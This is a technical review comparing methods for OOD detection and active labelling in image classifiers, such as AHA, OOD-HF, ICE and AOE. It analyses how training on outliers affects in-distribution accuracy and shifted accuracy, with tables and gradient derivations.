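| Ranks considered | Rank drawn | Answer | Ranks kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 5 | cat | 5–12 |
| 5–12 | 11 | ⊥ | 7–10 |
| 7–10 | 9 | dog | 9–10 |
| 9–10 | 10 | ⊥ | 9 |

The other four labels go to the nearest unlabelled pictures on either side of the threshold, at ranks 7, 8, 12 and 13. People label these ⊥, horse, cat and ⊥, so the eight labels include four class names and four ⊥s.

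The window halves with each answer only because the numbers in this example are small. In general, each answer shrinks the window by a factor of N^(2/k), where N is the number of pictures in the pool and k is the budget of answers. With 10,000 pictures and a budget of 1,000 answers, each answer shrinks the window by about 1.8%.

The paper's description of AHA has two problems for anyone implementing it. In the appendix, AHA chooses the window where the running count is lowest, but it should choose the one where the count is highest, as in the main text. The shrinking rule also leaves too few pictures to label. In the same example, the window would hold only 100 pictures after 250 search labels, with another 250 still to collect. The released code must handle this somehow.

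### Why near-boundary selection does badly in one paper and well in the other

The AHA paper compares seven labelling regions with a budget of 500. It uses the energy score and a pool with more semantic OOD pictures, at π_c = 0.4 and π_s = 0.3. Four of the regions are *oracles*, which use the true source of each picture and so aren't available in practice.

| Region | ID / shifted / semantic OOD | Shifted accuracy | FPR95 |
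|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle: down from the most OOD-like shifted picture | 0 / 92 / 408 | 85.8% | 7.5% |
| Oracle: up from the least OOD-like texture | 325 / 127 / 48 | 80.8% | 27.1% |
| Oracle: half of each | 177 / 79 / 244 | 83.1% | 9.7% |
| Oracle: around the true μ* | 14 / 237 / 249 | 88.9% | 4.8% |
| Top-k | 0 / 87 / 413 | 85.4% | 8.5% |
| Near-boundary | 67 / 263 / 170 | 87.6% | 9.5% |
| AHA | 17 / 219 / 264 | 88.8% | 4.7% |

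AHA does as well as the oracle that knows μ*, so having to search for μ* barely hurts its performance. Most of the examples labeled during the search probably fall near the threshold anyway, because the search window narrows quickly.

Near-boundary selection is competitive here, although it was clearly the worst rule in the OOD-HF paper. Its shifted accuracy is two points higher than that of top-k, and its FPR95 is one point worse. The two experiments differ in score, budget and mixture, and neither paper varies these one at a time for this rule.

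An OOD-HF experiment with mixed selection narrows down the cause. It used the original score and mixture but 500 labels. When nine-tenths of the selected examples were near the boundary, FPR95 was 16.1%, compared with 7.5% for pure top-k selection. A larger budget helps near-boundary selection a lot, but its FPR95 is still about twice that of top-k. The rest of the change must come from the score, the mixture or both.

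In each paper, the best practical rule was the one that divided the labels most evenly between the two losses. In the OOD-HF experiment, the boundary lay deep among known-class pictures, so labelling there gave 94 class names and 6 marks of ⊥. Labelling the top of the ranking gave a fairly balanced 57 and 43, so top-k may have been choosing examples close to μ* without any search. In the AHA experiment, the top of the ranking was mostly textures. The boundary had moved closer to the crossover, and labelling there gave 330 class names and 170 marks of ⊥.

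An even split between class names and ⊥ isn't enough, though. The half-and-half oracle got 256 class names and 244 marks of ⊥, almost the same split as the oracle around μ*, but its FPR95 was twice as high and its shifted accuracy was nearly six points lower. Many of its class names were for ordinary ID pictures, which the classifier already handles well. Its ⊥ pictures came from other parts of the ranking and evidently helped the detector less.

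The mixture also affects how much AHA improves on top-k. With the energy score and 1,000 labels, AHA's FPR95 was 2.2 points lower than top-k's when textures made up 30% of the pool, but about one point lower when they made up 10% or 20%. This makes sense because top-k uses too many of its labels on ⊥ examples only when OOD pictures are plentiful.

### How much selection adds to random labels

Both papers include the same random baseline, which uses 1,000 labels from the benchmark mixture. The next table compares it with several scores under each selection rule. *Least confidence* is based on the largest softmax probability, *entropy* on how evenly the probabilities are spread, and *margin* on the gap between the top two. BADGE tends to select a varied batch of pictures with large gradients.

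| Score | Top-k: shifted accuracy | FPR95 | AHA: shifted accuracy | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 89.2% | 9.5% | 89.2% | 9.5% |
| Least confidence | 90.2% | 8.4% | 90.1% | 5.3% |
| Entropy | 90.0% | 8.2% | 90.0% | 5.4% |
| Margin | 90.3% | 6.4% | 90.1% | 4.2% |
| Energy | 88.8% | 10.9% | 89.6% | 6.4% |
| BADGE | 88.7% | 8.8% | not reported | not reported |
| Gradient | 90.3% | 4.9% | 90.5% | 5.6% |

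Random selection is a strong baseline. It beat top-k with the energy score on both measures, and it beat BADGE on shifted accuracy. AHA's search gave better detection than plain top-k for four of the five scores, but slightly worse detection for the gradient score. Bai and colleagues describe the gradient score as AHA's best overall, though it has the second-highest FPR95 of the five, after energy.

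Labeling randomly chosen examples achieves about 93% of OOD-HF's accuracy gain over the ordinary classifier on this benchmark, and about 91% of its detection gain. When the gains are measured over SCONE instead, which already uses the pool without labels, the shares are 77% and 86%.

Selection still matters, mainly for detection. Choosing examples by gradient score instead of at random cuts FPR95 from 9.5% to 4.9%, so the detector accepts about half as many textures. For classification, choosing pictures well adds only about one point.

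Small differences between rules should be treated with some caution. Both papers test top-k with the energy score and 1,000 labels in what looks like the same set-up, but the OOD-HF paper reports an FPR95 of 10.9% and the AHA paper reports 7.5%. That 3.4-point gap is larger than many of the differences between scores in the table, though smaller than the 4.5-point difference between random choice and the gradient score.

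Selection should matter more when labels are scarce. The budget experiments support this for AHA against top-k, though neither paper tests random choice at other budgets. Each cell gives shifted accuracy, then FPR95:

| Labels | Top-k, gradient score, 10% textures | Top-k, energy score, 30% textures | AHA, energy score, 30% textures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 86.6% / 22.2% | 79.8% / 17.6% | 85.1% / 14.8% |
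| 500 | 90.0% / 7.5% | 85.4% / 8.5% | 88.8% / 4.7% |
| 1,000 | 90.3% / 4.9% | 88.3% / 5.4% | 89.5% / 3.2% |
| 2,000 | 91.1% / 3.6% | 89.9% / 2.6% | 90.5% / 2.0% |

AHA's lead in shifted accuracy shrinks from 5.3 points with 100 labels to 0.6 with 2,000. With 500 labels, it does slightly better than top-k with 1,000, so in this range the search is worth about half the labelling cost. (The AHA paper's text says that its shifted accuracy rises from 79.77%, but that is top-k's starting point.)

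The first 100 labels bring most of the gain in shifted accuracy. In the OOD-HF column, they add 11.6 points over the ordinary classifier, and the next 1,900 add 4.5. Detection needs more than 100 labels. With 100, OOD-HF still has a higher FPR95 on textures than the ordinary classifier's Mahalanobis score.

Random labelling would do much worse if OOD inputs were rare. If they made up 1% of the pool, labelling 1,000 random examples would yield only about ten ⊥ labels, close to the number that near-boundary selection got when it produced a poor detector. OOD inputs made up at least 10% of the pool in all of these selection experiments, so they provide little evidence about rarer OOD inputs, where a good selection rule should help most.

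### When ⊥ is a wasted answer

*Active learning* is the field of choosing which examples to label. *Open-set* active learning deals with pools that contain unknown classes, and usually aims only for accuracy on the known ones. Lyuo (2026), in *Energy-Based Open-Set Active Learning for Object Classification*, describes queries on unknown classes, which would be marked ⊥, as an inefficient use of the budget. The method removes likely unknowns with an energy-based filter before selecting pictures to label. *SAMOSA* (2025) likewise treats examples of unknown classes as irrelevant and selects atypical examples of the known classes. Both methods avoid the pictures that OOD-HF's top-k selection would choose.

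In *Few-Shot Graph Out-of-Distribution Detection with LLMs*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025) apply the same idea to networks of linked documents. A language model labels 200 random documents with a known class or "none", and a small network trained on those labels filters the rest. People then label documents that pass the filter, and the final classifier is trained only on those with a known class.

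On Cora, one of the four datasets, with ten labels per known class, this raised ID accuracy to 85.2%, from 81.6% for the best competing method, and AUROC to 88.1%, from 84.1%. Detection therefore improved without any ⊥ labels in the final classifier's loss, presumably because more of the budget went to known classes and produced a better classifier. On Citeseer, however, accuracy rose by only 0.2 points.

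The filter can also miss nearly all the OOD examples. In a sample from the PubMed dataset, 42% of the examples were OOD, but GPT-4o-mini marked only 0.5% of the sample as "none" when given a short prompt. A longer prompt raised that to 36.5%.

Other methods do train on ⊥ answers. *Joint Out-of-Distribution Filtering and Data Discovery Active Learning* (Schmidt, Schenk et al., 2025) divides unknown inputs into new classes worth adding and irrelevant material. For a driving system, a horse-drawn carriage might be a new class, while scenes from a gravel road might be outside its scope. The paper's method, Joda, is meant to find the carriages without paying for labels on the gravel roads.

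When an annotator marks a picture selected by Joda as irrelevant, Joda includes the picture in an outlier exposure loss with α = 0.5 and uses it to help set the threshold of an energy filter for the next round of labelling. Joda picks the threshold that maximises TPR − FPR on the labelled pictures. It adds a new class to its class list once the class has enough labelled examples.

In eight of ten dataset combinations, almost every picture that Joda selected for labelling belonged to a known or new class. Removing the outlier exposure loss and the filter reduced accuracy and the number of new classes found. Surprisingly, replacing outlier exposure with energy training also made results worse, even though outlier exposure's uniform target doesn't by itself lower the energy score that Joda's filter uses.

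Labeling unknown examples with their true classes, rather than just ⊥, can help the classifier tell known classes apart. Zong, Chi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Revisiting Unknowns*, using CIFAR-100 with 40 known and 60 unknown classes. They trained one network without the unknown pictures, one with all of them merged into a single extra class, and one with their true classes in an additional output. The network trained with true classes consistently had the best accuracy on known classes, while merging the unknowns sometimes lowered accuracy.

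Annotators in this setting mark unknown pictures only as ⊥, so Zong and colleagues try to recover the missing classes. Their method, E²OAL, groups the labelled pictures, known and unknown, by features from CLIP, a pretrained image-and-text model. It chooses the number of groups that best reproduces the known classes, because too few groups merge them and too many split them. The groups of unknown pictures then serve as extra classes in training. E²OAL also adjusts each round's selection to meet a target share of labels that are class names rather than ⊥, which lets developers directly control how the budget is divided.

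Some ⊥ labels are wasted even when a system must refuse unknown inputs. In the AHA comparison, top-k selection used 413 of its 500 labels on textures but detected new textures less well than AHA, which used 264. This left top-k with fewer than half as many class labels as AHA, and its shifted accuracy was 3.4 points lower.

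## Why can training on OOD examples lower accuracy, and by how much?

OOD examples use up labels that could have gone to the known classes. They can also lower accuracy directly, because the classifier and the detector usually share most of a network.

Training on OOD examples can lower ID accuracy, shifted accuracy or both, and the two drops can differ greatly in size. In a small experiment for the SCONE paper, Bai and colleagues trained WOODS and SCONE on handwritten digits, with corrupted digits and pictures of clothing in the wild pool. ID accuracy, measured on clean digits, was 97.9% for WOODS and 97.8% for SCONE. Testing only on clean digits would have missed the gap on corrupted digits, where WOODS got 88.1% and SCONE 96.5%.

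### How an outlier moves the class outputs

The losses are easiest to compare when written in terms of the energy score g. Its derivative with respect to any logit f_i is the softmax probability p_i, which gives these gradients (margins come in later):

| Loss on one picture | In terms of g | Gradient for logit i |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, correct class y | g − f_y | p_i − 1 if i = y, otherwise p_i |
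| Uniform target on a ⊥ picture | g − average logit | p_i − 1/K |
| Energy term on a ⊥ picture | g | p_i |
| Energy term on an ID picture | −g | −p_i |

Gradient descent moves each logit in the opposite direction to its gradient. Take the fox again, with logits (2, 1, 0) for dog, cat and horse and the label ⊥. One step of size 1 changes its logits as follows:

| Loss on the fox | Dog | Cat | Horse |
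|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform target | −0.33 | +0.09 | +0.24 |
| Energy term | −0.67 | −0.24 | −0.09 |

The uniform target pushes up the cat and horse outputs, although the fox is neither. Wu, Jiang and colleagues object to this in *Towards In-Distribution Compatible Out-of-Distribution Detection* because ordinary training should raise a class's output only for pictures of that class.

The two rows differ by one third for every class, and adding a constant to all the logits doesn't change the softmax, so the objection matters less for accuracy than it seems to. Both losses cut the lead of "dog" over "cat" by 0.42. Raising all the outputs by the same amount can spoil a score that depends on their level, such as the energy score, but it doesn't change which class has the highest output.

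Training on an OOD picture can lower accuracy because the classifier uses the same weights for every picture. Suppose training changes only the last layer, so each logit is a weighted sum of fixed features. A training step on the fox then changes another picture's logits by c times as much as the fox's, where c measures how similar the two pictures' features are and equals 1 if they are identical. Training the fox until its three logits are equal removes its one-point lead of "dog" over "cat", and also lowers "dog" relative to "cat" by c points in every other picture.

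The clear dog, with logits (6, 2, 1), leads by 4, so it is still classified as a dog after this change. The noisy dog, with logits (2.5, 2, 0.5), leads by only 0.5, so it is misclassified as a cat if c is above 0.5. Training on the same outlier can therefore lower shifted accuracy without changing ID accuracy. In a real network, the earlier layers also learn, and the cross-entropy on the labelled dogs counteracts the outlier's effect. But those dogs are clean pictures, so they protect the noisy ones only to the extent that the two have similar features.

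### How the energy term works against cross-entropy

Energy training also has a term for ID pictures, which raises their scores. It raises every logit in proportion to its probability, including those of the wrong classes. If the picture with logits (2, 1, 0) is really a dog, the two losses move its logits like this:

| Loss on a real dog | Dog | Cat | Horse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | +0.33 | −0.24 | −0.09 |
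| Energy term, α = 1 | +0.67 | +0.24 | +0.09 |
| Sum | +1 | 0 | 0 |

At α = 1, the total loss is (g − f_y) − g = −f_y, so the pushes on the wrong classes cancel exactly. No term in the loss then lowers the "cat" and "horse" outputs, and when α is above 1, they rise.

For this dog, that does no harm. Its lead over "cat" grows by 1 instead of the 0.58 that cross-entropy would give alone. The trouble comes with pictures that the network gets wrong. If a dog has logits (1, 2, 0), cross-entropy alone closes the gap between "dog" and "cat" by 1.42, and adding the energy term reduces that to 1. In general, a step changes the lead of the correct class y over class i by

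$$1 - (1-\alpha)(p_y - p_i)$$

When the network gives the correct class y a lower probability than class i, p_y − p_i is negative, and a larger α slows the correction. The energy term reinforces the network's current predictions, including the wrong ones.

Wu and colleagues analyze Liu and colleagues' loss without its margins. With a floor of c_in on the score g and a squared penalty, the weight on the conflicting push is 2α(c_in − g) while g is below the floor and zero once it is above. The margins therefore limit the conflict, since a network can satisfy both losses by giving a dog image a "dog" logit of 23 and low logits for everything else.

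Before the score reaches the floor, though, the squared penalty can make the conflict stronger. The CIFAR-10 picture in Liu and colleagues' example began with a score of 11.19. With their floor of 23 and α = 0.1, the penalty's effective weight is 2 × 0.1 × 11.81, or about 2.4, so an α of 0.1 is not small for this loss. The wrong-class outputs for that picture rise at first, because the penalty pushes them up harder than cross-entropy pushes them down. The two balance when the score reaches 18, and above that cross-entropy is stronger.

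### Three causes and a remedy

Wu and colleagues call these opposing pushes *contradictory gradient*, and they name two further causes of lost accuracy.

*False likelihood* means that a high logit doesn't show that a picture is typical of its class. For example, suppose pictures have a single feature z, with dogs clustered around z = 2 and cats around z = −2, each with a standard deviation of 1. The standard "dog" logit is then 2z − 2. A typical dog at z = 2 has a logit of 2, while an outlier at z = 6 has a logit of 10, even though dogs are about 3,000 times less common there. The outlier's logit is higher because the logit increases as a picture moves further onto the dog side of the boundary.

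The remaining cause is *distribution shift*, which Wu and colleagues use to mean the movement of features during training, not noise in the photographs. The uniform target moves the outlier from z = 6 towards z = 0, halfway between the two classes, and the outlier passes through the dogs at z = 2 on the way. While it is there, the network has to output "dog" for some pictures and equal probabilities for others with nearly the same features.

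Their remedy, ICE, short for In-distribution Compatible outlier Exposure, replaces the last layer. The new output for class i is h_i, the negative squared distance from the picture's features to a learned class centre, adjusted for the spread of the features. The detection loss is

$$L_{\text{det}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_{\text{in}}}\left[-h_y(x)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\bot}\left[-\log\left(1 - e^{\max_i h_i(x)}\right)\right]$$

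ICE pulls each ID picture towards its own class centre and pushes each outlier away from the nearest class centre. An outlier's loss is 2.35 at a squared distance of 0.1 and 0.02 at a squared distance of 4. The outlier at z = 6 is far enough away that ICE leaves it in place instead of moving it through the dog pictures.

The new layer doesn't make the classifier more flexible. All the classes share one estimate of spread, so the squared terms cancel in the softmax and the class boundaries are still straight lines in feature space. But the overall level of the outputs now reflects how typical a picture is.

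Wu and colleagues tested ICE on CIFAR-10, with 80 Million Tiny Images as the outliers. They either fine-tuned an existing classifier for 10 passes or trained a new network for 100. AUROC is the average over five OOD sources.

| Training | Accuracy, fine-tuned | AUROC | Accuracy, from scratch | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform target | 95.23% | 98.40% | 94.88% | 98.97% |
| Energy margins | 95.88% | 98.78% | 94.13% | 99.10% |
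| ICE | 96.02% | 98.96% | 96.38% | 99.16% |

The ordinary classifier had an accuracy of 95.11% and an AUROC of 90.82%, with the largest softmax probability as its score. Fine-tuning did not lower accuracy with any of the three losses. Training from scratch with the energy loss lowered accuracy by about one point, while ICE raised it by 1.27 points.

A further experiment casts some doubt on the explanation. Wu and colleagues trained a network with the ordinary last layer using a binary sigmoid loss, which avoids the contradictory gradients but not the other two problems. It reached 95.81% accuracy, closing about three quarters of the gap between energy training and ICE. Using the energy loss with the new layer gave 93.95%, slightly worse than with the ordinary layer. Wu and colleagues credit the combination of all their changes, but the choice of loss seems to account for most of the accuracy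 gain.

The comparison has no ICE network trained without outliers, so it is also unclear how much of ICE's gain over the ordinary classifier comes from them. On CIFAR-100, ICE again had the best accuracy, 77.74% against 76.01% for the ordinary classifier, but its FPR95 was the worst of the three outlier-trained networks.

### The cost in ID accuracy

The most careful measurements of ID accuracy come from Wan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *AOE*. They trained each network several times from different random starts, using outliers from classes that don't overlap with the known ones. The next table combines their results with Wu and colleagues' results for networks trained from scratch. ImageNet-200 is a set of 200 classes from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

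| Study and ID data | Ordinary | Uniform target | Energy margins | Extra class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 95.11% | 94.88% | 94.13% | – |
| Wu and colleagues, CIFAR-100 | 76.01% | 75.82% | 75.75% | – |
| Wan and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 95.06% | 94.63% | – | 93.83% |
| Wan and colleagues, CIFAR-100 | 77.25% | 76.84% | – | 75.96% |
| Wan and colleagues, ImageNet-200 | 86.37% | 85.78% | – | 86.27% |

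The uniform target lowers accuracy by 0.2 to 0.6 points in every row. On CIFAR-10, Wan and colleagues report standard deviations of about 0.3 points, so a difference of that size could easily disappear or reverse in a single pair of runs. The one-point drop from energy training on CIFAR-10 seems more reliable, because Bitterwolf and colleagues found nearly the same drop with different outliers.

The extra class lowered accuracy by more than a percentage point on both CIFAR datasets in these runs, barely lowered it on ImageNet-200, and didn't lower it on CIFAR-10 in Bitterwolf and colleagues' experiments. The outliers and the details of the methods differed, so these results don't show whether the extra class generally lowers accuracy.

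Harder outliers can lower accuracy much more. Wan and colleagues also tested DOE, a method that transforms outliers to make them harder for the current network. On ImageNet-200 its accuracy was 79.9%, about 6.5 points below the ordinary classifier, and it was slightly worse than plain outlier exposure at detecting OOD pictures. Its accuracy varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 3.1 points.

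For each outlier, AOE (Adaptive Confidence Outlier Exposure) divides the network's logits by a learned temperature T, between 1 and 10, and uses the resulting softer probabilities as the target instead of equal probabilities. For the fox and T = 2, the target is about 51% dog, 31% cat and 19% horse. If that target stays fixed during the step, the lead of "dog" over "cat" falls by 0.22, roughly half as much as with the uniform target.

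Wan and colleagues argue that this preserves real information, such as a school bus being more like a truck than like a cat. But it does so only for a time, because the target moves with the prediction, and for any T above 1 the two match only when all the logits are equal. AOE therefore pushes predictions toward the uniform distribution, as the uniform target does, but more slowly.

Training T jointly with the network is slower but still seems to help. On ImageNet-200, AOE trained this way was 0.7 points more accurate than outlier exposure, matching the ordinary classifier. On the two CIFAR datasets, the accuracy gain was smaller than the variation between runs. Detection improved on all three datasets, most on the OOD sources least like CIFAR-100, where FPR95 fell from 54.8% to 46.1%.

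Combining several versions of a network can make the drop in accuracy larger. Shinohara and Aizawa (2026), in *Rank-1 Weight-Corrected Trainable Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, saved a CIFAR-100 network after every pass through the training data and then learned the best weighted combination of the saved versions. Their correction gives the strongest component of the last layer's weights its own coefficient, because earlier work linked that component to overconfidence on OOD inputs.

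| Method | Accuracy without outliers | Accuracy with outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 73.94% | 73.94% |
| Weight averaging | 72.55% | 69.94% |
| Corrected weight averaging | 75.04% | 72.69% |

Outlier exposure lowered accuracy by 2.6 points with plain averaging and 2.4 with the correction. Under fine-tuning, the reported accuracy was the same to the hundredth of a point with and without outlier exposure. Two separately trained networks rarely agree that closely, so the figure may have been copied from one table to the other. If so, these results don't show how outlier exposure affects accuracy under ordinary fine-tuning. For the corrected network, the 2.4-point drop came with a fall in FPR95 on house numbers from 68.3% to 59.9%, using the energy score.

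### The ID cost with human labels

The best evidence on how training on human labels affects ID accuracy is the AHA experiment with 19 kinds of corruption. Bai and colleagues also ran AHA on ImageNet-100, which has 100 ImageNet classes, with iNaturalist plant photographs as the semantic OOD data.

| Data and method | ID accuracy | Shifted accuracy | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WOODS | 94.94% | 81.72% | 1.65% |
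| CIFAR-10, SCONE | 94.86% | 90.29% | 7.62% |
| CIFAR-10, AHA | 94.67% | 92.06% | 0.07% |
| ImageNet-100, WOODS | 86.49% | 44.46% | 10.50% |
| ImageNet-100, SCONE | 87.64% | 65.34% | 27.13% |
| ImageNet-100, AHA | 86.02% | 72.74% | 2.55% |

On CIFAR-10, AHA's ID accuracy is 0.19 points below SCONE's and 0.27 points below WOODS's, or about 20 to 30 pictures in 10,000. It is also 0.17 points below the ordinary classifier's 94.84%. The differences from SCONE and WOODS are tiny but very consistent, since AHA has the lowest ID accuracy of the three for all 19 corruptions. These don't count as 19 independent tests, though, because all the runs start from a pretrained network, probably the same one.

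ID accuracy seems to fall slightly as the number of labels grows. In the budget experiments, AHA's ID accuracy went from 94.93% with 100 labels to 94.75% with 500, 94.50% with 1,000 and 94.41% with 2,000. The ⊥ labels may not be responsible for the whole drop, because a larger budget also adds more noisy pictures labeled with class names, and learning to classify noisy pictures of animals may make the network slightly worse at clean ones. In the tests of α, the detection loss seems to contribute somewhat, at least for OOD-HF, whose ID accuracy fell by 0.16 points as α rose from 1 to 10.

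The gap is larger on ImageNet-100, where AHA's ID accuracy is 1.6 points below SCONE's, though only 0.5 below WOODS's. But its shifted accuracy is 7.4 points higher than SCONE's, and FPR95 falls from 27% to under 3%. The comparison includes only methods that use the wild pool, and SCONE might be more or less accurate than an ordinary classifier, so these results don't show how much training on OOD examples changes ID accuracy.

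### The cost in shifted accuracy

The largest drops in accuracy on shifted data come from the AHA paper's baselines. With house numbers as the semantic OOD source, energy training on the wild pool cut this accuracy from 75.1% to 20.7%, and outlier exposure cut it to 37.6%, compared with the 10% expected from guessing.

These figures need careful reading. Bai and colleagues describe both baselines only as trained on unlabelled wild data. Neither loss can pick out the house numbers without labels, so the natural reading is that every wild picture served as an outlier. The losses thus show what happens when nine in ten OOD labels are wrong. Averaging over all five semantic OOD sources gives a fuller picture:

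| Training | ID accuracy | Shifted accuracy | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier, energy score | 94.8% | 75.1% | 32.9% |
| Outlier exposure on the pool | 94.1% | 41.3% | 12.2% |
| Energy training on the pool | 92.3% | 31.1% | 8.8% |
| WOODS | 94.9% | 69.2% | 14.8% |
| SCONE | 94.4% | 84.1% | 19.3% |
| AHA | 94.5% | 90.0% | 3.5% |

Outlier exposure on the pool lowered shifted accuracy by 34 points but ID accuracy by less than one point. The labelled training pictures come from the same source as the pool's ID pictures, so training on them with cross-entropy keeps pushing predictions for both towards the correct classes. Nothing similar protects accuracy on the noisy pictures. If the network can tell them from clean ones, it minimises the uniform-target loss on them by giving each class a probability of 10%. It still classifies 41% of them correctly because some of the effect of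 its earlier training remains.

The corruption experiments fit this account. WOODS correctly classifies only 38% of pictures with frosted-glass blur and 53% of those with Gaussian noise, but about 95% of those with changed brightness, fog or slight blur. Mildly corrupted pictures look enough like the labelled ones that training on the labelled ones protects accuracy on both.

Outliers that belong to no known class can still lower accuracy. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* describes a CIFAR-10 network trained with a uniform target on pictures from 597 other classes. This experiment produced the drop of over 10% in shifted accuracy, and the paper also reports significantly lower ID accuracy. Wan and colleagues used the same outliers and the same type of network, a ResNet-18, but their ID accuracy fell by only 0.4 points. If the two sets of runs are comparable,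 shifted accuracy fell more than twenty times as much as ID accuracy.

*The Best of Both Worlds* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2024) reports the same pattern in a wider comparison. All six of the tested methods that train for OOD detection, including outlier exposure, energy training, WOODS and SCONE, had lower accuracy on shifted data than an ordinary classifier. Some lost about 15% under slight noise. The result for SCONE contradicts the nine-point gain in the table above. Bai and colleagues' wild pool contained the same type of noise as the test, which may explain the difference.

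### A theorem about the conflict

Zhang and colleagues also prove a lower limit on the loss for shifted pictures. For a network that uses the largest softmax probability as its score, with L_det(x) as the uniform-target loss on one picture,

$$R_{\text{cov}}(f) \ge C - \sqrt{2}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_{\text{semantic}}}\left[L_{\text{det}}(x) - \log K\right]^{1/2} - 2d$$

R_cov is the average cross-entropy on shifted pictures, and C is a constant that depends on the data and the kind of network. The middle term shrinks as detection training succeeds and reaches zero when the network gives all classes equal probability on every semantic OOD picture. As this term shrinks, the lowest possible loss on shifted pictures goes up.

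The size of the effect depends on d, the largest amount by which two networks of this kind can disagree more, on average, on shifted pictures than on semantic OOD pictures. It lies between 0 and 1. If two networks can agree completely about every house number while disagreeing completely about every noisy animal, d is 1.

Zhang and colleagues argue that d is limited in practice because semantic OOD pictures are very diverse and some closely resemble known classes. But even if 10% of the semantic OOD pictures were indistinguishable from shifted ones, d could still be as high as 0.9. Deep networks are flexible enough that d may well be large for noisy animals and house numbers, and then the theorem guarantees little. The theorem describes a real conflict for pictures that a network can't tell apart, such as a badly degraded horse and a deer, but it doesn't show that the conflict is unavoidable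 for most pictures.

Zhang and colleagues explain the effect of energy training by its gradient, which lowers the largest logit most and so tends to even out the probabilities. Their method, DUL, uses a detection loss that raises the network's uncertainty about whether an input comes from the training distribution and is meant to leave its uncertainty about the class unchanged. In their results, DUL matches the best methods at detection without losing accuracy on shifted inputs. The separate ID/OOD output serves a similar purpose, although its detection loss can still affect classification through the shared layers.

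### What the label "dog" changes

Labeling a noisy picture with its class addresses the problem directly. Suppose the wild pool contains the noisy dog, which has softmax probabilities of 57% for "dog" and 35% for "cat". If the developers treat the whole pool as outliers, one step with the uniform target cuts the lead of "dog" over "cat" by 0.23. If an annotator labels the picture "dog", one step with cross-entropy raises that lead by 0.77.

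The swing is exactly 1, whatever the logits are, because the uniform target reduces the lead by p_dog − p_cat and cross-entropy increases it by 1 − (p_dog − p_cat). Labeling the picture with its class therefore both removes it from the outlier set and adds an update toward the correct class. Marking it only as "in scope", without naming a class, just removes it from the outlier set.

The class name also counters the side effects of correct ⊥ labels. In the last-layer example, if the fox and the noisy dog had moderately similar features, fitting the fox could reduce the lead of "dog" over "cat" on the noisy dog by up to half a point, enough to leave the two classes tied. One training step on the noisy dog's own label more than restores that lead. The step also restores some of the lead of "dog" on the fox, which then needs further training. The last layer can eventually fit both labels unless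 the two pictures' features are the same up to scale. In that case, more labels won't help until the earlier layers learn to separate the pictures.

In AHA and OOD-HF, one picture labeled ⊥ may count for far more than one labeled with a class name. The class names still seem to have the larger effect overall, since AHA's mean shifted accuracy is 15 points higher than the ordinary classifier's.

AHA's slightly lower accuracy on the mildest corruptions may have the same cause as its loss of ID accuracy. With slight Gaussian blur, for example, AHA classifies 94.58% of the shifted pictures correctly and WOODS 94.78%. That gap is about as large as AHA's loss of ID accuracy, which makes sense if the network processes such pictures almost as if they were ID.

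Class names may matter even more when the shift is larger than the one noise causes. Bai and colleagues tested AHA on PACS, a dataset of seven classes in four styles: photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Each test used a style held out from the labelled training data. AHA's average accuracy was 92.7%, against 85.5% for ordinary training and 89.0% for the best method designed for such shifts. Accuracy on cartoons rose from 80.8% to 93.5%. The comparison probably favours AHA, because its annotated wild pictures presumably came from the held-out style, which the other methods weren't trained on.

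### Is there a general trade-off between accuracy and detection?

ID accuracy alone does not show whether a training method is good or bad for detection. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, tested this on 56 ResNet-50 networks, all trained on ImageNet but with different methods. They applied 21 detection scores to each network and averaged AUROC over those scores and eight OOD test sets.

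Among networks no more accurate than the standard ResNet-50 (76.19%), detection improved with accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.38. Most of these networks had been adversarially trained, which lowers accuracy. Among the more accurate networks, detection declined slightly as accuracy rose, with a correlation of −0.08. Across all the networks, the correlation was 0.04.

A correlation of −0.08 is close to zero, so the "fall" is better read as the end of the improvement. The decline was pronounced for some scores and absent for one. Krumpl and colleagues included no network trained for OOD detection, so their study doesn't measure how much ⊥ labels lower accuracy. But it does show that ID accuracy can't stand in for detection performance, especially among the more accurate networks.

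The study also shows that, conversely, training for accuracy can damage detection. Krumpl and colleagues trace part of the decline to strong regularisation such as MixUp, which trains a network on blends of two pictures and their labels. These methods compress the features and narrow the range of the largest logits, so ID and OOD pictures overlap more.

MixUp, one of the AHA baselines that uses no outliers, raised shifted accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 75.1% to 79.2%, but its FPR95 on house numbers was 97.3%, compared with 35.6% for the ordinary classifier. Its AUROC was 18.8%, so it usually scored a house number as more ID-like than a CIFAR-10 picture.

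Another baseline that used no outliers, SharpDRO, is a method for making classifiers robust to shift. It improved on the ordinary classifier in both kinds of accuracy, reaching 79.0% on shifted data and 94.9% on ID data. It also had a lower FPR95 on all five semantic OOD sources, including a drop from 35.6% to 21.2% on house numbers. An ordinary classifier's accuracy and detection can therefore be improved together without anyone labeling OOD pictures.

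## When is a loss of accuracy worth the better detection?

AHA accepts far fewer OOD pictures than an ordinary classifier with an energy score, but its ID accuracy is slightly lower. A point of FPR95 is worth much less than a point of accuracy if OOD inputs are rare, and possibly much more if they are common or dangerous. To compare the two, it helps to treat the classifier and detector as one system and count its errors.

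The system can make three kinds of error: it can accept an ID input but misclassify it, refuse an ID input, or accept a semantic OOD input. The first toy set has four ID and four OOD pictures. With the threshold at 2.5, the system makes two errors, misclassifying the half-hidden dog and accepting the deer. With the threshold at 4, it refuses both, and its only error is refusing the dog. This lowers the TPR from 100% to 75% but loses no correct classifications, because the system misclassified the dog at the lower threshold.

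### The best rule for refusing

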